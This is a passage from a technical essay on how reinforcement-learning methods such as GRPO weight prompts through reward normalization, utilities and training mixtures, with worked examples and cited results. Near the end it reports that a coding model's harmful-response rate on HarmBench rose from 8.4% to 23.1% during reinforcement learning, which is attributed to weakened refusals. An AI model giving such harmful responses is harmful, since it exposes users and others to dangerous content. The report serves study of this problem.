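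The spread reflects importance here only to the extent that the designers built it into the reward. The weights add up to 10, so an uncomfortable step loses a fifth of the full reward and a crash loses all of it. In any one step, a crash is therefore penalized only five times as much as a jolt, a much lower ratio than most passengers would choose.

The spread also depends on how often the planner fails. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the rewards for a scene are zero because of violations, and the others have mean $m$ and variance $v$. Tang and colleagues show that the variance is

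$$(1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,m^2$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $v = 0.0025$, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.05 for a safe scene and 0.39 when a quarter of the rewards are zero. It falls to 0.09 when 99% are zero and to zero when all of them are. Keeping the spread therefore gives priority to dangers that the planner sometimes avoids, but it can't help with a danger that the planner never avoids.

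### Scales that nobody chose

Designers can also set a reward's scale by accident. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using two hand-written rewards. A format reward of 0 or 1 checks the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compares the tool calls with reference answers. Over five runs, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation improved correctness as much as standard GRPO did, but failed to converge on the format reward.

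The different ranges of the two rewards are a plausible explanation. Suppose the responses to one prompt differ only in format, with half of them correctly formatted, and the responses to another differ only in correctness, where half get the lowest score and half the highest. The spreads are 0.5 and 3, so without the division the second prompt counts six times as much. The correctness reward probably has the wider range because it combines three checks (tool name, parameter names and parameter contents), not because anyone judged it six times as important. Format matters too, since a tool call in the wrong format may not run at all.

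Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose two responses are graded on two tests, each worth a reward of 0 or 1, and the first response fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second response passes one test, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. Standardizing the totals gives −0.71 and +0.71 in either case, so passing two tests counts no more than passing one. Liu and colleagues instead standardize each reward before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. In the tool-calling runs, this method scored higher than GRPO on both rewards.

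It removes the arbitrary range of each reward but keeps some differences between prompts. Developers can then give a larger weight to any reward they want to matter more. However, Liu and colleagues found that weights often fail when one goal is much easier than another, because the model still optimizes for the easy one. They had more success giving the easier reward only when the response meets a threshold on the harder one.

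The driving reward already had a similar condition, since comfort earned nothing during a crash, but training with GRPO still neglected crashes. A condition like this changes which response to a prompt is best but doesn't make one prompt count more than another, so it can't replace the differences in reward spread that division removes.

PopArt, a DeepMind method for training one agent on many Atari games, addresses an older version of this problem. Points aren't comparable across games, so the games with the highest scores would otherwise dominate training. PopArt rescales each game's returns using running estimates of their mean and spread. But it uses one scale for a whole game, so a decisive moment can still count for more than a trivial one. GRPO uses a different scale for every prompt, which would be like rescaling every moment of a game separately.

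### Rewards learned from comparisons

When rewards come from a reward model, nobody directly sets the gaps between them. In a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards measures how consistently judges prefer one to the other, and real reward models reflect this only loosely. A large spread is therefore weak evidence that a prompt matters, but a very small spread often suggests that the differences are mostly error.

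Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the division in this setting in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 real user prompts, generating eight responses to each and scoring them with a public reward model. They ran ordinary GRPO and two versions that also reward responses for differing from one another in wording or in meaning. Each result below shows the score with the division, then without it.

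| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Dropping the division improved eight of these nine results, and the one decline is well within the margin of error.

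They attribute this to dividing by the reward spread, which amplifies errors on prompts where the responses are about equally good. Suppose the true rewards have a spread of 1 on prompt A and 0.05 on prompt B, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on both. With raw rewards, B accounts for about 5% of the signal and half of the noise variance. After division, it accounts for 20% of the signal and 96% of the noise variance.

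The benchmarks make this explanation more likely than one based on importance. AlpacaEval gives every prompt the same weight, so a policy can't gain there merely by concentrating on the prompts that matter most to users. The KL penalty may also be a confounder, because dropping the division changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty. A run that divided all rewards by the spread of the whole batch would have helped separate the two effects.

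Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related result about noise. Let $\hat g_x$ be GRPO's estimate of prompt $x$'s update from $K$ responses, and $g_x$ its average over many such estimates. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_x - g_x\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\nu_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}\,G_x^2$$

where $G_x$ is again how strongly the parameters respond to the prompt. With a noise level of 0.1, the fraction $\nu_x^2/\sigma_x^2$ is 0.04 at a spread of 0.5 and 0.25 at a spread of 0.2, so the minimum error is about six times as large for the second prompt. Without the division, the corresponding minimum is $\nu_x^2 G_x^2/K$, which doesn't depend on the spread.

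The noise is part of the spread, so the fraction can't exceed 1, which limits this amplification. Dividing also scales a prompt's signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same for that prompt. The harm comes from giving noisy prompts a larger share of the total update.

The proof assumes that each response's reward has a fresh random error that averages out to zero. That covers an environment where luck affects the result, but not the reward model that Li and colleagues used, which gives the same response the same score every time. A fixed error can be worse than a random one because it doesn't average out. If a reward model scores responses that open with a compliment slightly higher, dividing by the spread can turn that small difference into a full-sized training signal on every prompt where nothing else separates the responses.

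Wang and colleagues' own experiments don't clearly show that division hurts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and GRPO and Dr. GRPO reached nearly the same peak success on three of them. On the fourth, FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. FrozenLake was the only task with random outcomes, so by the noise argument Dr. GRPO should have done better there. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of division, though, because Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats long responses.

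Their remedy is to drop the prompts with the lowest reward variance from each update. With GRPO, this raised peak success by 9 points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and by 1 to 2 points on two mathematics tasks, but lowered it by 3 points on FrozenLake. When they increased the randomness in FrozenLake, the benefit of filtering lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80% and above. At that level, much of the variance comes from luck rather than better or worse decisions, so filtering by variance no longer selects the useful prompts.

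### Right-or-wrong rewards

If a program marks answers right or wrong without mistakes, the reward contains no noise, and the spread, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, depends only on the pass rate. Keeping differences in spread therefore can't protect the more important prompts.

The remaining argument for the division is about speed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends it as a way to choose the size of each training step. The argument uses *curvature*, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. When curvature is high, a large step is risky because the gradient may soon point in a different direction, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

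They prove that, close to the current parameters, a prompt's curvature is at most

$$\tfrac{5}{2}\,X^2\,\sigma_x$$

where $X$ is a constant that limits the size of the features the policy uses. A prompt with a small spread lies on a flat stretch, where a larger step is safe. Dividing by $\sigma_x$ provides that larger step. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one right answer and that the log-probabilities depend on the parameters in a simple linear way, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

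If prompts also have gradients at right angles to one another, GRPO has a better guarantee than raw rewards whenever the average spread, over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A pass rate of 20% or 80% gives a spread of 0.4, so the condition holds when most prompts are hard or easy. These guarantees only limit how slow each method can be, so the method with the better guarantee isn't always faster.

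The theorem assumes that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, so training on one prompt doesn't affect another, as when each prompt has its own parameters. Ge and colleagues measured the angles in a real run and found that they were close to right angles at the start, but the gradients became more coupled as training went on. The theorem therefore applies least to the later stage, when prompts compete and their weights affect which policy training produces.

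They deal with this by introducing a second method, IS-GRPO, which samples each prompt in proportion to its spread and then divides its gradient by twice that spread. Its average update is

$$\sum_x \frac{\sigma_x}{\sum_{x'}\sigma_{x'}}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta V_x}{2\sigma_x} \;=\; \frac{1}{2\sum_{x'}\sigma_{x'}}\sum_x \nabla_\theta V_x$$

IS-GRPO divides by $\sigma_x$ in the step size but samples prompts in proportion to $\sigma_x$, so the two factors cancel. On average, it moves the policy in the same direction as raw rewards do when training samples all prompts equally often. The guarantee that allows prompts to interact therefore applies to a method that keeps the differences in spread overall. This supports dividing by $\sigma_x$ as a way to train faster, but not as a way to decide what the policy should be good at.

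In the experiments, the benefit of dividing by each prompt's spread depended on the model and the data. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and compared dividing by each prompt's spread, dividing by the spread of the whole batch, and not dividing. All three methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that gave any signal had similar pass rates. By step 300, dividing by each prompt's spread was about 3 points ahead of not dividing on easy problems and 7 points ahead on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but didn't close.

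With a 7-billion-parameter model and harder training problems, the per-prompt version again did best on a separate competition test, but this was a single run. When the same model trained on a set it had already mostly solved, the three versions finished within one standard deviation of each other over three runs.

Other results on right-or-wrong tasks also show small differences. Li and colleagues report that dividing by the reward spread neither helps nor harms on mathematics. In the TinyZero and CPGD runs, GRPO, which does this division, finished close to methods that don't. A developer who trains only on checkable answers can probably choose whichever version trains more steadily.

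### One prompt, one vote

Dividing by the spread stops any prompt from dominating, but it is still a choice about how much each prompt counts. A simple case shows the weighting rule it follows.

Take again the policy with a single probability $h$ of answering at length, where $\Delta_x$ is prompt $x$'s reward gap in favour of a long answer. The spread is $|\Delta_x|\sqrt{h(1-h)}$. With raw rewards, the pull on $h$ is $\sum_x q(x)\,\Delta_x$. After division it becomes

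$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\Delta_x}{\sigma_x} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}\sum_x q(x)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_x)$$

Only the sign of the gap remains, so each training prompt counts equally. The model is trained toward whichever answer length, long or short, earns more reward on the majority of prompts.

Suppose 51% of prompts favour long answers by 0.01, and 49% favour short ones by 6. Training on raw rewards leads to short answers, and training on standardized rewards leads to long ones. If the prompts in the second group are greetings, it may be better to follow the majority's slight preference. If they are messages from people who have just swallowed poison, long answers are a terrible result, and standardized rewards would still favour them however large the gap became. Standardizing also amplifies small errors in the reward model. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores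 one 0.001 higher, that difference counts as much as a gap of 6 on another prompt.

A real language model can tell these prompts apart and can answer them at different lengths, so the vote decides only what the prompts have to share. But the rule behind the vote, variance normalization, is still a principle of fairness, applied here to prompts rather than people.

A developer can avoid both extremes by using one divisor for each type of prompt instead of one for each prompt. For example, if medical prompts have a typical spread of 0.4 and greetings a typical spread of 2, dividing all medical rewards by 0.4 and all greeting rewards by 2 gives both types a typical spread of 1, so they count equally. This preserves differences within each type, so a question about a dose can still count for more than a question about a vitamin if the reward model gives its answers a wider spread. The developer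 can then multiply the medical rewards by 10 if medical prompts matter 10 times as much. Someone has to justify the 10, but using raw or standardized rewards also sets a relative weight. In this example, medical prompts typically get a fifth of the weight of greetings under raw rewards and the same weight under standardized ones.

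## What happens when the principles disagree

Suppose further training can make a policy more likely to ask a clarifying question before it answers. The question annoys people who want to look something up quickly, but it improves answers to medical questions and drafts of letters and reports. As in the earlier examples about answer length, assume the policy has a single habit for all prompts, so the prompt weights determine whether it asks.

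### One habit under four principles

In this example, quick lookups make up 70% of real use, drafting 25% and medical questions 5%. Their stakes are 1, 2 and 50, and their improvability is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The habit makes the result one unit worse on a lookup and one unit better on a drafting task or a medical question. Each row of the table shows the weighted sum of these effects under one set of weights.

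| Weight | Lookups | Drafting | Medical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.70 | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Frequency times stakes | −0.70 | +0.50 | +2.50 | +2.30 |
| Improvability | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Equal weight per type | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Two principles favour the habit and two count against it. Only the signs of the totals are comparable, because each row's weights add up to a different number.

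Under frequency times stakes, the total stays positive as long as medical stakes are above 4, well below the 50 used here. The total depends more on how reliably asking helps. If asking improves only one medical answer in ten and makes no difference to the rest, the total falls to +0.05. Under equal weight, splitting lookups into weather, sport and definitions changes the total from +1 to −1.

### How the default can change direction

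Unnormalized expected reward uses training shares and reward gaps instead. Suppose lookups make up 50% of the training set, drafting 40% and medical questions 10%. Judges prefer a lookup answer without the question 88% of the time, which is a gap of 2.0. They prefer drafts with the question 62% of the time and medical answers with it 60% of the time, which are gaps of 0.5 and 0.4. The pull on the shared habit is then

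$$S = -0.5 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.76$$

so training makes the question rarer.

Now suppose the developer gives the judges vaguer instructions for lookups. The judges disagree more, and only 57% prefer the answer without the question. The gap for lookups falls to 0.3, and $S$ becomes −0.15 + 0.20 + 0.04 = +0.09. Training now makes the question more common for everyone, although nothing relevant to the four principles has changed.

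GRPO divides by the reward spread, which leaves only the direction of each gap. The total is then −0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0 because lookups make up exactly half of the training set, so the habit doesn't change.

### Deriving a weight from a stated goal

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, propose a general definition of the right weight. A developer first states a utility $U$, a number that scores the whole pattern of pass rates across prompts. The right weight on a prompt is the derivative of $U$ with respect to that prompt's pass rate. In symbols, if each pass rate $p(x)$ changes by a small amount $\epsilon\,k(x)$, the weight $w(x)$ is whatever makes this hold:

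$$U(p + \epsilon k) - U(p) \approx \epsilon \sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,k(x)$$

REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL are special cases in which $U$ is the average of $h(p)$ over prompts, each with its own function $h$. If $U$ is the expected benefit in deployment, $\sum_x d(x)\,s(x)\,p(x)$, the weight is $d(x)\,s(x)/q(x)$, which is the same weight that frequency times stakes gives.

A utility can also compare prompts. Suppose a developer wants a high average pass rate $\bar p$ but dislikes inequality between prompts, and so chooses the average minus the variance of the pass rates. The weight is then $1 - 2\,(p(x) - \bar p)$, which depends on the average as well as the prompt's own pass rate. If the average is 60%, a prompt with a pass rate of 20% gets a weight of 1.8, and one with a pass rate of 90% gets 0.4.

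The definition covers the value of a higher pass rate but not how easily training can raise it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a definition based on the prompts themselves would also capture the effect of parameter updates but is generally too hard to compute.

They argue that no utility is best for every purpose. MaxRL uses the principle of maximum likelihood, which has well-known optimality properties in statistics. Those properties assume a fixed population to estimate, whereas in reinforcement learning the data change with the policy. They also compare choosing a utility to choosing a risk measure in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where researchers have never settled on one measure and treat the choice as dependent on the designer's attitude to risk.

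One family of utilities from that field connects REINFORCE to MaxRL. For right-or-wrong rewards, its weight works out to

$$w_\eta(p) = \frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta\,\big(1 + p\,(e^\eta - 1)\big)}$$

When $\eta$ is close to zero, every prompt has a weight of 1, as in REINFORCE. When $\eta$ is very large, the weight is proportional to $1/p$. At $\eta = 3$, a prompt with a pass rate of 10% gets 3.6 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 50%. The mathematics does not determine which $\eta$ to use.

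Disagreement in another field doesn't prove that a best utility can't exist. The example of the clarifying question supports that claim more directly. Someone who wants to please as many users as possible would drop the habit, someone who wants to do the most good would keep it, and neither would have miscalculated.

CurveRL's utility is the average of $\log F(p(x))$, where $F(p)$ is the fraction of recent training prompts with a pass rate of $p$ or lower. A prompt's weight is $f(p)/F(p)$, where $f$ is the density of prompts at that pass rate. Suppose 40% of recent prompts have a pass rate of one in eight and 20% have a pass rate of two in eight. The weights are in the ratio 0.4/0.4 to 0.2/0.6, so the easier prompts get a third of the weight of the harder ones. If the developer changes the training set so that each group makes up 30%, the easier prompts get half the weight of the harder ones,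 even though no pass rate has changed.

### The best method depends on the measure

Sun and colleagues trained two base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows the average chance, in percent, of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) and within 64 attempts (pass@64).

| Method | 1.7B model, pass@1 | 1.7B model, pass@64 | 4B model, pass@1 | 4B model, pass@64 |
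|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

On the smaller model, GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64, so whether it improved the model depends on how many attempts users get. CurveRL has the highest average in every column, although its lead over MaxRL at pass@1 is too small to mean much. On the February 2026 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the ranking of the three methods on the smaller model reversed between pass@1 and pass@64, which the averages don't show. Pass@1 was 3.8 with GRPO, 3.2 with MaxRL and 3.0 with CurveRL, while pass@64 was 15.5, 17.7 and 21.0, respectively.

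Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain why the number of attempts matters. They prove that, with a KL penalty, training for pass@k has the same ideal policy as ordinary training with each prompt's rewards multiplied by

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

where $p^*$ is the prompt's pass rate under that ideal policy. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and two prompts with pass rates of 1% and 80% under the reference model. Ordinary training would ideally raise them to 7% and 97%. Training for pass@4 multiplies the hard prompt's rewards by about 1.7 and the easy prompt's by about 0.03, and would ideally raise the pass rates to 24% and 81%.

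In tests on the AIME 2026 competition, models trained for pass@2 or pass@4 usually improved less on a single attempt than models trained in the ordinary way, but outperformed them when given more attempts.

Two policies can also have the same average score and suit different people. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. They trained the first on mathematics, structured output, office tasks and multiple-choice questions. They trained the second on these and on instructions in Indian languages, with extra rewards for answering in the right language and not repeating itself. Both averaged 66.12% over 33 benchmark scores, but the second was 21.7 points better at following instructions in Hindi and 13.1 points worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

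A developer choosing only by a weighted average of these two test scores should prefer the second version unless programming gets more than 62% of the weight. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training mix, because several other settings changed too and each version comes from a single run.

### Combining the principles

Frequency and stakes can be combined by multiplying them, which gives expected benefit. Averaging principles is less reliable. A developer undecided between frequency and equal weight might average their totals for the clarifying question, −0.40 and +1, and get +0.30. But if the developer first rescales each principle's weights to add up to 1, the totals are −0.40 and +0.33, and their average is −0.03. The sign of the average therefore depends on a scaling step that neither principle justifies.

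Including improvability in the target, rather than only in the training schedule, can reverse the result. Multiplying all three quantities gives

$$-0.42 + 0.10 + 0.25 = -0.07$$

whereas frequency times stakes gives +2.30. The policy would drop a habit that does more good than harm, only because lookups are easier to improve.

Frequency times stakes gives medical questions 68% of the weight. A cap on each type's weight limits the damage if the estimate of 50 is too high. With a 50% cap, and the excess divided between the other types in proportion to their weights, the total falls from +0.62 to +0.42 (with weights that add up to 1). A floor protects prompts that would otherwise get almost no weight. If the developer weights by frequency but guarantees medical questions 20% of the weight, the total rises from −0.40 to −0.18. The floor would have to reach 32% to change the sign of that total.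 With three types, the cap can't be lower than one third, and even that would leave the other total positive, so the developer still has to choose between the principles.

**Tolerances.** Ramesh and colleagues start from a rule that maximizes the average result over tasks while keeping the results of any two tasks within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. In the version they solve, each unit of weight shifted to the worst task carries a penalty of $\varepsilon$, so a task loses weight only if it is more than $\varepsilon$ ahead of the worst one. Suppose three tasks have success rates of 80%, 75% and 50%. With a tolerance above 30 points, all three keep equal weight. With a tolerance of 28 points, the first task loses its third of the weight to the worst one. Below 25 points, the worst task gets all the weight. The tolerance makes the compromise between equal weight and priority for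 the worst task explicit, but the weights change abruptly as it varies.

Combining rules doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues tried combining CurveRL's weights with weights based only on each prompt's pass rate, both by adding them and by multiplying them, and neither combination improved the results.

### Counting the same thing twice

Stakes can be factored into sampling, rewards or the KL penalty, and different people may be responsible for each. Suppose the people who collect data sample each type of prompt in proportion to its frequency times its stakes, and the people who design rewards also multiply each type's rewards by its stakes. Medical questions then have a weight of 0.05 × 50 × 50 = 125, which is 99% of the total instead of the intended 68%.

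The KL penalty makes this mistake easy to miss. If one team triples the rewards for medical questions and another cuts the KL coefficient for those questions to a third, the ideal policy is the same as if the rewards alone had been multiplied by nine.

Stakes also count twice if a developer scales up rewards for high-stakes prompts when those rewards already reflect severity, as when clinicians have scored a dangerous answer at −50 and a dull one at −1. A constraint on grave harms is less prone to this, because its extra weight can fall to zero once the policy meets the limit.

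Difficulty can also count twice, once in how often prompts are sampled and again in how they are weighted. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training models to reason about images, includes a scheme that samples each category in proportion to $(1 - \text{accuracy})^{0.475}$. A category with 20% accuracy gets 1.9 times as many samples as one with 80%. If a developer combined this scheme with an algorithm that weights prompts by $1/p$, the ratio of their total weights would be about 7.7 for prompts at those average pass rates.

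Filtering can shift training further towards hard prompts. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) describes removing every mathematics problem that another model solved in more than four of eight attempts.

A developer can also cancel a weight by accident. If they multiply a medical prompt's rewards by 50 before GRPO standardizes them, dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor. The developer has to apply the weight after standardization or sample the prompt more often.

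### What developers would have to publish

To work out which weights a developer chose, outsiders would need to know the following for each type of prompt:

- its share of training prompts, before and after filtering, and its share of real use;
- the range and typical spread of its rewards, and any factor for stakes;
- how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, including any division by the spread and the KL coefficient;
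- any floor, cap or constraint;
- the reason for its share.

Typical gradient lengths would help too. Wu and colleagues note that when a few tasks have very large gradients, developers have to lower the learning rate to keep training stable, which slows progress on the other tasks.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains, comes closest to this standard. It gives the number of training prompts in each domain. For the version that answers without a chain of thought, 23% of the prompts are mathematics, 22% code, 19% instruction following, 14% tool use, 13% reasoning and 9% knowledge. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, doesn't divide by the standard deviation and has no KL penalty. Apart from some adjustments for stability and length, it maximizes unnormalized expected reward with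 a weight of 1 on every prompt.

JetBrains gave knowledge a small share because it found that too many multiple-choice questions can hurt instruction following. Its report doesn't explain why a model for programmers trains on slightly more mathematics than code, and it doesn't compare the shares with real use.

None of the six domains covers safety. On HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 8.4% to 23.1% during reinforcement learning. JetBrains attributes this to a known tendency of such training to weaken refusals. A type of prompt that is left out of training has no weight in the objective, however high its stakes. JetBrains doesn't report testing whether adding safety prompts would have prevented the rise.

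Raj and colleagues publish the shares, the reward coefficients and the normalization for their second version, which they haven't released. Mathematics makes up 40.5% of its prompts, a figure that resulted from filtering prompts by difficulty and capping the number from each source, not from a weight anyone set. They warn that the actual training shares can differ, because the algorithm discards prompts whose responses all receive the same score. For the version they did release, they name the four sources and describe the normalization but don't give the shares.

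Other reports explain their mixtures in different ways:

- *Olmo 3* (2025) describes roughly equal amounts of data from four domains, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following because training on them seemed most effective. This combines equal weight with improvability.
- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives one stage's mix as about 55% multiple-choice questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. It explains why these domains share a stage (no loss on benchmarks, and similar response lengths and checking times) but not why they have these proportions. Instruction following improved in that stage, despite a far larger share of multiple-choice questions than JetBrains used.
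- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) refers to an earlier report for its method of building the mixture.
- *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* takes its proportions from an earlier paper, so a choice made for one model also set the weights for another.
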